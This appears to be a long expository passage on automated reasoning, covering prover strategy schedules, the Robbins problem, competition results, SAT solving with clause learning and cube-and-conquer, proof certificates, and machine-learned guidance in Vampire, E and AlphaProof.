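A modern prover has dozens of settings, including the ranking of terms, the mix of age and weight, and the restrictions on inference. After a small change, a prover that found a proof in two seconds may not find it in a week, and nobody can reliably predict which setting will suit a new problem. Geoff Sutcliffe, who runs the championship (the CADE ATP System Competition, or CASC), notes in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (2026) that provers solve most problems quickly and very few slowly. If a prover hasn't found a proof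 after a few seconds, restarting with different settings is therefore usually better than continuing.

E's developer, Stephan Schulz, has thoroughly tested about 1,615 strategies and built 420 of them into the program. E sorts each problem into a class by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether they contain equations. Each class has a schedule of strategies, starting with the one that solved the most problems in past tests. Each later strategy is the one that solved the most problems the earlier ones had missed. Such a schedule is a crude form of learning, since it is based on results from earlier problems rather than a theory of why a strategy works.

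The 2026 version of Prover9 gives a rough measure of how much schedules help. It keeps McCune's inference algorithms but runs 96 strategies in parallel, ordered by a small decision tree. In its developer's own tests, it solved about a third more problems than the 2009 version, though part of this gain must come from the additional processor cores and a new filter for irrelevant axioms.

### The Robbins problem

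The most famous result of a saturation prover concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of its laws. With + for "or" and n for "not", they are:

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third one:

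- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's equation, because "(x or y) and (x or not-y)" equals x. The open question was whether Robbins's equation and the first two are enough to derive Huntington's. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski later studied the problem with students.

The first real progress came from an easier problem, finding extra assumptions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. According to *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996), Steve Winker learned of the original problem in 1979, and Larry Wos of Argonne National Laboratory suggested this approach. Argonne's provers easily showed that n(n(x)) = x was one such assumption. Winker then proved by hand, with some insight from the provers' searches, that much weaker assumptions were also enough. One is that some C and D satisfy n(C + D) = n(C).

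Winker's lemma gives the prover many more equations to aim for. A direct proof has to derive Huntington's equation for arbitrary x and y, but with the lemma, the prover only needs to derive n(C + D) = n(C) for some C and D, however complicated. The negated goal becomes n(x + y) ≠ n(x), where x and y are variables, so any derived equation of the form n(C + D) = n(C) contradicts it and completes the proof.

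McCune tried to prove this version with EQP, a prover that handles only equations. EQP has the first two axioms built into its unification, so it needs no steps to rearrange a sum. It treats all 1,680 ways of ordering and bracketing a sum of five different terms as the same term. McCune also limited equations to a weight of 70, roughly the number of symbols in them. This limit made the search incomplete, so if EQP had failed, the question would have remained open. EQP found a proof on 10 October 1996, after running for about eight days on an IBM workstation and using about 30 megabytes of memory.

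Dean and Naibo report that EQP kept 49,548 equations from 2,612,977 rewriting attempts, or about one in 53, after weeks of failed runs with other settings. McCune also gives eight days for the run in his web account, but he doesn't give these counts. The 13-line proof Dean and Naibo describe may not be the one from October. The journal version, which McCune summarises in *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, has simpler proofs and uses a different condition of Winker's, C + D = C.

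EQP later proved Winker's lemmas too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* lists a run of 1,902 seconds for the condition C + D = C and one of 608,688 seconds, about seven days, for n(C + D) = n(C). The program could therefore find the steps of Winker's argument, but people had chosen the halfway point. Their choice divided one search of unknown length into two of about a week each.

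EQP found its proof after running for eight days, and the proof then needed checking. EQP could not yet write out its steps in enough detail, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter to a detailed proof of the same theorem, which a very simple program then checked. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, all proofs known in 2000 came from EQP's.

### What the competitions show

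CASC takes its problems from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a large public library. The organisers choose mostly problems that some provers can solve and others can't. They also shuffle the formulas so that a prover can't benefit from the way someone happened to write them. The table shows how many problems each of five provers solved in 2025, according to TPTP's official results.

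| Prover | First-order theorems (500) | Equations only (300) | Sledgehammer problems (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 455 | 263 | 434 |
| E 3.3.0 | 364 | 222 | 429 |
| iProver 3.9.3 | 367 | 205 | did not enter |
| Twee 2.6.0 | did not enter | 258 | did not enter |
| Prover9 (2009 version) | 119 | did not enter | did not enter |

Vampire, which TU Wien develops with several other universities, won all eight divisions that year. Sutcliffe (2016), in *Things you Can't do With a Vampire*, had already counted 14 wins in a row in the first-order division. TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025) also claims that Vampire solved more problems than all the other systems combined. That can't be right if the scores are simply added up, since E and iProver together had 731 first-order solutions.

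The comparison with Prover9 shows how much theorem provers have improved since 2009. Vampire solved almost four times as many first-order problems, though it could use eight cores and Prover9 used only one. Year-to-year progress is harder to see. The previous version of Vampire, which ran outside the ranking and did not have to output proofs, solved 466 first-order problems, 11 more than the new one. The new version's score of 455 out of 500 doesn't mean that it can prove 91% of all theorems, because the selection leaves out problems that no prover has solved.

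Twenty-three systems competed in four divisions on 27 July 2026, and Vampire won all four, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). Its new version includes neural networks, trained on TPTP, that help pick the given clause. Vampire also does very well on research questions that suit it. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) found that it could prove every true implication that this large collaboration had considered.

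### Induction, new concepts and large libraries

Provers are much weaker at proofs by induction. In first-order logic, induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each formula, and the formula that works is often not the goal itself. For example, suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Knowing that the sum so far is some square doesn't help with the next step. The induction succeeds only for the stronger statement that the sum is n², which a prover has to guess from infinitely many candidates. Vampire has had rules for induction since about 2020, according to the timeline in *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat, Coutelier and colleagues, 2025). Such rules can build induction formulas from the clauses the prover already has, but the right generalisation may not resemble any of them.

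New concepts are difficult for a similar reason. Resolution and superposition rearrange the symbols in the problem, and some provers add names for parts of formulas, but these steps don't invent useful definitions like the ones in Cook's proof of the pigeonhole principle. A smaller group of programs generates its own conjectures and tries to prove them. *Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes one that derives basic laws of arithmetic and the formula for the sum 1 + 2 + … + n from definitions alone. It still needed a list of conjectures from a person for the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes.

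A mathematician who uses a proof assistant may have tens of thousands of earlier theorems available, but the next proof needs perhaps five. Every irrelevant theorem gives the loop more clauses to combine, so provers often filter the axioms before searching. A common method, SInE, starts from the symbols in the goal and adds axioms that share their rarer symbols, then axioms that share rare symbols with those, and so on. The 2026 version of Prover9 turns SInE on for problems with more than 128 axioms. If the filter removes an axiom that the proof needs, the prover won't find that proof, however long it searches.

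Sledgehammer passes goals and possibly relevant facts from the proof assistant Isabelle to outside provers. Vampire solved 43% of the problems in the table's Sledgehammer column, compared with 91% in the first-order division. Some of the failures may be due to insufficient facts. The successes took about two seconds on average, and E solved 36 problems that no other entrant did.

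## How do SAT solvers exhaust spaces too large to list?

A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, too many to test one at a time. SAT solvers handle much larger formulas because a single contradiction can rule out an enormous number of assignments.

### Nine numbers and two colours

In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann (2017) explain the method with a small puzzle. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c are all the same colour. This can be done for the numbers from 1 to 8 by colouring 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue. With 9 included, there are 512 colourings to consider.

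Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is red. There are 16 sums, and each gives two clauses. For 1 + 2 = 3, one clause requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue.

If every part of a clause but one is false, the last part has to be true. For example, if 1 and 3 are blue, 2 must be red. That may leave another clause with only one open part, and so on. *Unit propagation* works through these consequences until it runs out of them or reaches a contradiction. If it runs out, the solver picks a number and considers both colours. Heule and Kullmann split on 1, then 3, then 5. With 1 blue, there are three cases:

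| Chosen colours | Forced colours, in order | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 blue | 2 and 4 red, 6 blue, 7 and 9 red | 2 + 7 = 9 is all red |
| 1 blue, 3 red, 5 blue | 4 and 6 red, 2 and 7 blue | 2 + 5 = 7 is all blue |
| 1 blue, 3 and 5 red | 2 and 8 blue, 6 and 9 red | 3 + 6 = 9 is all red |

The cases where 1 is red are the same with the colours swapped, so six dead ends account for all 512 colourings. The first row covers 128 of them.

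The choice of splitting variable matters a lot. Heule and Kullmann use a simple heuristic that picks the variable that appears most often in the shortest clauses. It starts with 1, which appears in seven of the 16 sums, more than any other number. Splitting on 1 and 3 ends two of the four cases in a contradiction, while splitting on 8 and 9 would leave all four open.

### Learning from a conflict

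Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published a backtracking search with unit propagation in 1962. The search can repeat work because it keeps no record of why a branch failed. Suppose a solver makes 1 blue, sets 40 variables unrelated to the puzzle, and then makes 3 blue. It reaches the contradiction in the first row of the table. Backtracking changes the latest choices first, so the solver could reach the same contradiction again for each of the 2^40 combinations of the unrelated variables.

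*Conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL) avoids this repetition. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, credit the design to GRASP, a solver from the 1990s, and its speed on large formulas to a successor called Chaff. The loop works like this:

```
repeat:
    propagate
    if some clause is now false:
        if no choices are in force: report "no solution" and stop
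        trace the conflict back to the choices that caused it
        add a clause that forbids this combination of choices
        jump back to the earliest point where the new clause forces a value
    else if every variable has a value: report the solution and stop
    else: choose a variable and give it a value
```

In the puzzle, the first contradiction comes from making 1 and 3 blue, so the solver learns the clause "1 is red or 3 is red". It undoes the choice for 3 but keeps 1 blue, so the new clause makes 3 red. The solver then tries 5 blue and reaches the second contradiction. This one depends on 1, 3 and 5, but 3 is red only because 1 is blue, so the solver learns "1 is red or 5 is red". That forces 5 to be red and leads to the third contradiction, which depends only on the choice to make 1 blue. The solver learns "1 is red" and no longer needs the first two learned clauses. In the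 same way it learns "3 is blue" and "5 is blue", after which propagation reaches a contradiction with no choices in force, so the puzzle has no solution.

Learning doesn't save any work in such a small example, since the solver still reaches six dead ends. But with the 40 unrelated variables, the first learned clause would prevent all the repetitions, and the solver could jump back over the 40 choices in one move. A learned clause with k parts excludes one in every 2^k assignments, so in a formula with 1,000 variables, a clause with ten parts excludes 2^990 assignments. The original clauses already implied that none of these was a solution, but the learned clause lets the solver detect this much earlier through propagation.

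Solvers use heuristics to control the rest of the loop. They prioritize variables involved in recent conflicts, delete most learned clauses to save memory, and often restart from an empty assignment while keeping the remaining ones.

On formulas from hardware checking, the combination was up to 100 times faster than any other approach. Fichte and colleagues also describe a comparison of 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, which showed that better algorithms had contributed more than better hardware. Modern solvers still do badly on some random and cryptographic formulas, and on the pigeonhole formulas, whose shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long.

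### Splitting the problem first

CDCL is good at finding short refutations but performs poorly when there are none, because it concentrates on recent conflicts and doesn't assess the formula as a whole. An older method, *look-ahead*, spends far more time on each choice. It tentatively sets a variable to true, propagates, and measures how much the formula has shrunk, giving the most weight to new short clauses. It then repeats this with the variable set to false. The best variable to split on is one that simplifies the formula a lot in both cases.

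*Cube-and-conquer* combines the two methods. A look-ahead solver first divides the problem into up to several million cases, called *cubes*. Each cube is defined by a list of choices, such as "1 blue, 3 red, 5 blue". A CDCL solver then solves each cube, and thousands of processors can work on different cubes independently.

Splitting a problem into cubes brings gains beyond those from parallel computing. In Heule, Kullmann and Marek's *Solving very hard problems*, the best number of cubes usually lies somewhere between one, which is pure CDCL, and so many that look-ahead solves the whole problem. With that number, the combination is often at least ten times faster than either method alone. They suspect that hard problems tend to have a tree-like overall structure, which look-ahead can split, and smaller parts in which different branches can share learned clauses.

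### The Pythagorean triples

Cube-and-conquer settled the Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether the positive integers can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Nobody had known the answer, and Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

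*Local search* found a colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about one CPU-minute. It starts with a complete colouring and changes colours to remove violations. It can find a solution but can't show that none exists. Ruling out every colouring up to 7,825 took more than 40,000 CPU-hours, according to Heule and Kullmann. The original paper, *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016), gives about 35,000 hours for solving and another 16,000 for checking.

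The team first simplified the formula. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be dropped, because the number can be coloured last to keep the triple from being all one colour. Repeating this step left 3,745 variables. Since red and blue are interchangeable, the team also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often. A look-ahead solver then made a million cubes of 12 to 49 choices each, and a second round of splitting produced about 40 billion smaller cubes, far fewer than the 2^7825 possible colourings.

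The look-ahead heuristic depended on three numerical constants. The team estimated that the job would take about 300,000 CPU-hours with the standard settings, which suit random formulas. Adjusting the constants by hand reduced this to 35,000. On five randomly selected subproblems, the tuned version was between 1.2 and 6 times faster. Heule and Kullmann later estimated that it had reduced the number of cases by at least two orders of magnitude compared with alternatives such as the simple rule from the nine-number puzzle. The search was still exhaustive, but it was practical only because people had adapted the heuristic to this problem.

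The computation also partly explains why 7,825 is the limit. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 are both red, while 625 and 7,800 are both blue. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This does not explain why those four numbers must have these colours.

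### Checking an answer of "no"

Anyone can check a proposed colouring in about a second. Checking a solver's answer that no colouring exists is much harder, and the solver is a large, heavily optimised program that may have bugs. Solvers therefore write out the clauses they learn, and a separate, simpler program checks them in order.

To check a clause, this program assumes that every part of it is false and runs unit propagation. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause is a valid consequence. For "1 is red or 3 is red", it makes both numbers blue and goes through the first row of the table. The proof is complete once the program has confirmed the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The check doesn't depend on why the solver chose a particular variable.

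The standard format, DRAT, also allows steps that remove some solutions, as long as at least one remains if there were any. A proof can therefore use symmetry, which reduces the proof of the nine-number puzzle from six added clauses to four. DRAT is essentially as powerful as extended resolution, so it can also express a short proof of the pigeonhole principle, though a solver still has to find one.

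The proof for the Pythagorean triples problem took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues instead published the cubes, a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can recreate the proof in about 13,000 CPU-hours. A checker must also confirm that no colouring falls outside all the cubes, which is another SAT problem.

Even a correct proof could be irrelevant if the mathematics was translated into clauses incorrectly. In this case the translating program had only 19 lines. *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* describes a later project that formalised the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq, including the translation and the division into cubes. Certificates have since become routine. SAT Competition's *Output Format* required solvers in the main track of the 2026 contest to output proofs of unsatisfiability for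 formally verified checkers.

### "Brute reasoning" and "alien truths"

Heule and Kullmann call this kind of exhaustive search "brute reasoning". They describe the reasoning as "blind and uninformed" and consider this an advantage. That description fits unit propagation better than it fits a heuristic hand-tuned for one problem.

Heule and Kullmann also call a statement "alien" if it is short and provable but has only very long proofs. The four-colour theorem doesn't qualify, because people designed its few hundred cases and the computer only checked them. The result that a Sudoku needs at least 17 given digits to have a unique solution comes closer. Its proof has about 5.5 billion cases, but Heule and Kullmann call it only "weakly alien", because people understood the division into cases and plain enumeration could handle it. With a fully alien truth, any division that people could understand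 would have far too many cases to enumerate, but a solver finds a different division that is manageable.

Mathematicians often object that such proofs explain nothing. Heule and Kullmann reply that for safety questions, knowing the answer matters more than understanding it, if the proof has been checked. They add that some statements may have no short proof, so rejecting long ones would leave "random holes in our knowledge". People can also study a huge proof to see which clauses it used, or try to shorten it.

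The argument about safety is convincing, because an engineer who wants to know whether a railway signal can fail needs a reliable answer more than an elegant one. The claim about mathematics is more speculative, because nobody has shown that the Pythagorean triples result has no short proof. The known lower bounds apply to restricted systems such as resolution, and mathematicians can use many other methods.

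A conventional proof can later replace part of a solver's result, as happened with the Erdős discrepancy problem. Paul Erdős conjectured that, however the natural numbers are coloured red and blue, one colour will outnumber the other by any given amount among the numbers d, 2d, 3d and so on, for some d and some stopping point. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to produce a proof, about a gigabyte long, that a lead of more than two is unavoidable once the colouring reaches 1,161. Terence Tao proved the full conjecture by conventional mathematics the following year. His proof means the computation is no longer needed to show that such a limit exists, but the exact number 1,161 still depends on the solver.

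### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a more recent case, human proofs eventually covered everything the SAT solver had proved. Fair-division theorists had asked whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that any envy disappears after removing any single item from the envied bundle, a division they call EFX. *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) turned the question into a SAT problem. For each person and each pair of bundles, the formula has a variable that records which bundle the person prefers. Its clauses require that no possible division is EFX.

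For three people and seven goods, a solver took about 30 hours to show that no such preferences exist. With eight goods, it found a counterexample in about 20 hours, which surprised the researchers. They used another solver to look for patterns in the counterexample, and then built a more symmetric one with a short proof that a person can check. They also found a conventional but long proof for seven goods. Because small mistakes in an encoding can change its meaning, they proved in Lean that their encoding was correct. The question is still open for four or more people when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

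A finite computation can also support a theorem about infinitely many cases. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) improves bounds for Norin's conjecture, which concerns colourings of the edges of high-dimensional cubes. The general argument is a human proof by induction and probability, and a SAT solver handles the case analysis that people had to do by hand in an earlier version.

Symmetric problems remain difficult for SAT solvers, which may refute the same case repeatedly in different forms. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) studies committees of five people who each rank a list of alternatives and decide every pair by majority. It shows that the smallest number of alternatives for which some pattern of majorities is impossible is between 13 and 22. An earlier team had run a general SAT solver for six weeks on one very symmetric pattern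 with 23 alternatives without getting an answer. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan wrote a program that places one alternative at a time and uses the symmetries to skip equivalent cases. It ruled out the pattern in 22 hours on a laptop. They then split the problem into cubes, which an ordinary SAT solver could refute with checkable proofs.

General solvers are also getting better at removing symmetries. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the sequential and parallel winners of the 2026 SAT Competition both used a program called Satsuma to do this before searching. More hardware alone helped little. The parallel winner solved 300 problems with 32 cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and a version with 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds, which allowed five times as much processor time, solved 301.

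### Language models as solver developers

So far, researchers in this field have mostly used language models to write the solver's code. In the AutoSAT project, Yiwen Sun and colleagues had language models write new heuristics for a CDCL solver. With these heuristics, the solver beat the older MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat Kissat, one of the strongest solvers, on only four.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents rewrite entire solvers. The agents started with five human-written solvers from the 2024 competition and revised them over 70 rounds, testing each version on that year's problems. Automatic checks removed versions that crashed or failed validation. People also gave the agents an initial set of rules, and the agents did worse without it. In the researchers' own runs, the best resulting solver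 solved 347 of the 2025 competition problems, compared with 334 for that year's winner. The models' knowledge is built into the finished solver's code, and the solver's "no" answers can be checked like any other solver's.

According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 competition put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks and excluded them from the regular prizes, so the regular winners don't show which approach is ahead. There is less evidence on whether models can write good encodings. One paper at a 2026 workshop used AI agents to attempt the reverse task of recovering the original problem from a bare list of clauses.

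A model can also make choices while the solver is running. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose the splitting variables in cube-and-conquer. With one attempt at each of 100 competition problems, the model solved 46 and the best handwritten heuristic solved 52. With five attempts, both solved 53. The extra attempts favored the model because its choices varied between attempts, while the heuristic's changed little. The training formulas had at most 600 variables because longer formulas would not fit into the model's input. A poor choice could waste time in these tests, but it couldn't make the solver miss a solution, because every split keeps both branches.

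## What changes when a trained model chooses the next step?

The effect of a trained model is easiest to measure in a saturation prover, where the model chooses the given clause and the inference rules stay the same. Every derived clause is still a valid consequence, whichever clause the prover picks first. In most other provers a poor choice can matter more, because the search may never return to an option it passes over.

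### Learning which clauses end up in proofs

Jakubův and Urban (2017) added such a model to the prover E in *ENIGMA*. They ran E on many problems and kept the runs that succeeded. Each clause E picked in those runs became a positive example if it appeared in the final proof and a negative example if it didn't. They trained a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups using counts of short paths through each clause. For instance, ¬S(x, y), from the example about size, contains the path "negative, S, variable" twice. The classifier gives each kind of path a weight and labels the clause useful if the weighted sum of the counts is above zero.

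E picks the clause with the lowest score. In the best setting, a clause scores 1 if the classifier labels it useful and 10 if not, plus 0.2 per symbol. E therefore picks a "useful" clause of 40 symbols, which scores 9, before a "useless" clause of 3 symbols, which scores 10.6.

The test used 200 algebra problems from a 2016 competition, with 1,020 similar problems for training. One strong strategy of E solved 22 of the 200, and the best combination of it with the classifier solved 41. The classifier added little time, since it took about 10 microseconds per clause, roughly as long as E's own heuristics.

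The classifier labelled 97.6% of its training examples correctly, but labelling every clause useless would have been right 97% of the time, because there were 219,012 negative examples and only 6,821 positive ones. It recognised only about one in eight of the useful clauses. Jakubův and Urban then repeated each positive example ten times in the training data. Overall accuracy fell to 93%, but the new classifier recognised 82% of the useful clauses, and the prover solved five more competition problems with it. For a guide of this kind, missing a clause that the proof needs is a worse mistake than picking an unnecessary one.

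### A neural network inside Vampire

ENIGMA's first classifier relied on symbol names, which worked because its problems all came from one area of algebra. In a mixed library such as TPTP, the same name can mean different things in different problems. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, therefore built a network for Vampire that ignores names. One part reads the whole problem once, before the search starts, and turns each symbol and each starting clause into a list of numbers. During the search, two smaller parts compute similar lists for each new clause, one from its symbols, which generalises the usual criterion of weight, and one from the steps that produced it, which generalises age. A last part combines everything into a single score for the clause, which stays fixed for the rest of the run.

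Suda's software trains the network on Vampire's successful runs. For every moment in a run when Vampire picked a clause, the software adjusts the network so that the clauses that ended up in the proof score higher than the others waiting at that moment. Vampire then runs again with the improved network and solves more problems, which provide more training examples.

After about two dozen rounds and some refinements, the guided version solved 20% more problems than Vampire's default strategy, on problems outside the training set and with a limit of about ten seconds each. On problems that both versions solved, the guided one needed on average 5.5 times fewer picks. The network used around a third of the computation, so if every pick took the same time, the search would be nearly four times as fast overall. A constant speed-up extends an exponential search by only a step or two, so a 20% gain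 in problems solved is larger than it may look. In a separate experiment with longer runs, the guided version also proved 49 problems that no prover had solved before, according to TPTP's records.

*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) repeated the training on problems from TPTP and the libraries of three proof assistants.

| Source of the problems | Default strategy | With a trained network | Gain |
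|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (15,500, also used for training) | 8,511 | 10,864 | 28% |
| Mizar (5,000 unseen) | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101% |
| Isabelle (5,000 unseen) | 2,178 | 2,715 | 25% |
| Coq (5,000 unseen) | 399 | 772 | 93% |

These are large gains for a network of about 250,000 weights. But a network trained on one source usually did worse on the others than Vampire did without a network. The only exception was the network trained on TPTP, which helped with Mizar problems, and that advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle the way each source translates its problems into logic, and learn little about proving in general. A single network trained on all four sources did nearly as well as the four separate networks, though training it took 17 days.

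Guidance also adds less when a prover already runs many strategies. Chvalovský and colleagues ran a program for 20 days to find good strategies, then built schedules from the results. With a limit of about 12 seconds, a schedule that included guided strategies solved 12% more TPTP problems than one without them. Without a tight limit, the advantage shrank to 4%. A varied set of handwritten strategies therefore already provides some of what the network learns.

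Another of their experiments compares the benefit of a better search order with that of a smaller search space. Vampire's default strategy solved 55% of the TPTP problems. Without the restrictions on inference that keep the number of clauses down, it solved 40%. Adding a trained network to guide the unrestricted search raised this to 61%, which more than made up for the larger space. Using the restrictions and the network together gave the best result, 70%.

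### Premise selection and hammers

A trained model can also help before the search starts by choosing which facts from a library to give the prover, a task called *premise selection*. Filters such as SInE look for shared symbols, whereas a trained selector learns from the facts that earlier proofs used. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes a typical two-stage design. A fast model turns the goal and every fact into lists of numbers and keeps the facts whose lists point in nearly the same direction as the goal's. A slower model then reads the goal together with each remaining fact and reranks them. Facts that a successful proof used are the positive training examples, and facts that the selector retrieved but the proof didn't use are the negative ones. These labels are imperfect because an unused fact might be essential to a different proof.

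A *hammer* selects relevant facts (premise selection), translates them and the goal into first-order logic, runs one or more classical provers outside the proof assistant, and then rebuilds the proof inside it. Sledgehammer does this for Isabelle and CoqHammer for Coq. Rebuilding the proof there prevents a bug in the translation or the outside prover from letting a false theorem through. CoqHammer takes only the short list of facts used in the outside proof and passes it to Coq's own proof commands.

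Results on the Mizar library suggest how much harder it is to find a proof when the prover must also choose which facts to use. Chvalovský and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which ENIGMA and related methods proved about 75% of the theorems when given only the facts from the human proof, and about 60% when they could draw on everything earlier in the library.

### Searching over tactics

A hammer either finishes a goal or fails. For longer proofs, a program can search over the proof assistant's commands, called tactics. The *policy*, usually a language model, takes the current goal and proposes several tactics with a probability for each. The proof assistant runs them, rejects any that produce an error and returns the new goals for the rest. The *value* is a second estimate, of how promising each new position is. The program stores all of this in a tree and repeatedly chooses which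 branch to extend.

Extending only the branch with the highest value would make the search depend on a few early estimates, which may be wrong. Many systems therefore add a bonus for branches that the search has neglected. In a common version, which comes from the game-playing program AlphaZero, the search follows the tactic *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

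Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through *a* so far, P(a) is the policy's probability for *a*, N(a) is the number of times the search has followed *a*, and N is the sum of these counts over all tactics at this position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose c is 1 and the goal is to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². The policy gives a probability of 0.7 to "simplify" and 0.2 to "use induction on n". After 16 visits, the search has followed "simplify" 15 times, with an average value of 0.40, and induction once, with a value of 0.35.

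- Simplify: 0.40 + 0.7 × 4/16 = 0.575
- Induction: 0.35 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.75

The search follows induction, although its probability and value are both lower than those of "simplify". If the new position is worth only 0.25, the average for induction drops to 0.30 and its score to about 0.575. The score for "simplify" is now about 0.580, so the search goes back to it. The search tries an unlikely tactic early but keeps returning to it only if the results are good.

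Induction replaces the goal with two others, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1, and both need a proof. Alternative tactics are joined by an "or", since only one has to succeed, while the goals a tactic leaves are joined by an "and". A search that treats these goals separately can save a lot of work, as a lemma halfway through a proof can.

A search can't always solve goals separately. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 through an unknown number m, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. A program that solves the first by setting m to 7 makes the second impossible to prove, so the search has to keep the two together until it has chosen m.

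Language models began to propose proof steps in this way with OpenAI's GPT-f in 2020. HyperTree Proof Search, from 2022, built its search around the division into separate goals. According to *Nazrin* (2026), HyperTree Proof Search also introduced multiplying the estimates for goals that must all be proved. If two goals have estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the tactic that produced them gets an estimate of 0.45.

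### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system of this type. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and works in Lean. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

People have written far fewer proofs in Lean than in ordinary mathematical language, so training AlphaProof first required obtaining enough problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the final collection contained 80 million formal statements, about 80 for each original problem. Many translations must have changed the meaning, but a mistranslated problem is still a Lean problem that AlphaProof can practise on. Even a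 false statement can be useful, because AlphaProof tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it.

The model first trained on mathematical text and code, and then learned to imitate the steps of human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. After that, AlphaProof improved through its own attempts:

1. Pick a statement from the collection.
2. Search for a proof or a disproof, using the model to propose tactics and estimate values.
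3. If Lean accepts the result, add its steps to the training data.
4. Update the model and repeat.

Easy problems teach the model little and hopeless ones waste time, so NanoProof, an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search, gives less weight to theorems it has repeatedly proved and to those it has never proved after several tries. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a post by one of AlphaProof's developers, reports that the system also started with short searches and gradually made them longer.

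The reward favours short proofs. In NanoProof, it is minus the depth of the proof, which is the number of steps on its longest branch. If a tactic leaves two goals with estimated depths of 2 and 7, the estimated total depth is 8, one for the tactic and 7 for the harder goal. AlphaProof also passes back the value of the hardest goal. This makes sense because every goal needs a proof, so progress on an easy goal is worthless if the hard one is false. It also rewards splitting a problem evenly, because two branches of five steps count as shorter than a single chain of ten.

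For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training during the attempt. It generates variations of the target problem, tries to prove them, learns from the successes and returns to the original. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, there are hundreds of thousands of variations, including simpler versions, more general ones and related lemmas. Rute's *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (2024) suggests why this might help so much. When a program samples many separate proofs, nothing it learns in one attempt carries over to the next, and even a tree search shares only the opening steps of its branches. Training on variations changes the policy used in later attempts. In the simple model of a 20-step proof, raising the chance of a right step from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the average number of attempts from about a million to about 27,000.

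This method takes a lot of computation. Kripner and Straka list the reported figures in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days. The main training took 80,000, which would be more than 200 years on a single chip. Training on variations took another 500 for each target problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest's six problems, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and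 a half hours.

People and other software also did part of the work before the search began. All three problems that AlphaProof solved asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all pairs (a, b)", but a proof search needs a definite statement to work on. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper, quoted by a reader in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to help generate hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one every time. The tactic search didn't come up with the answers, but I wouldn't count this heavily against the result, because guessing the answer to an olympiad problem is often much easier than proving it.

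### Step-by-step provers in 2026

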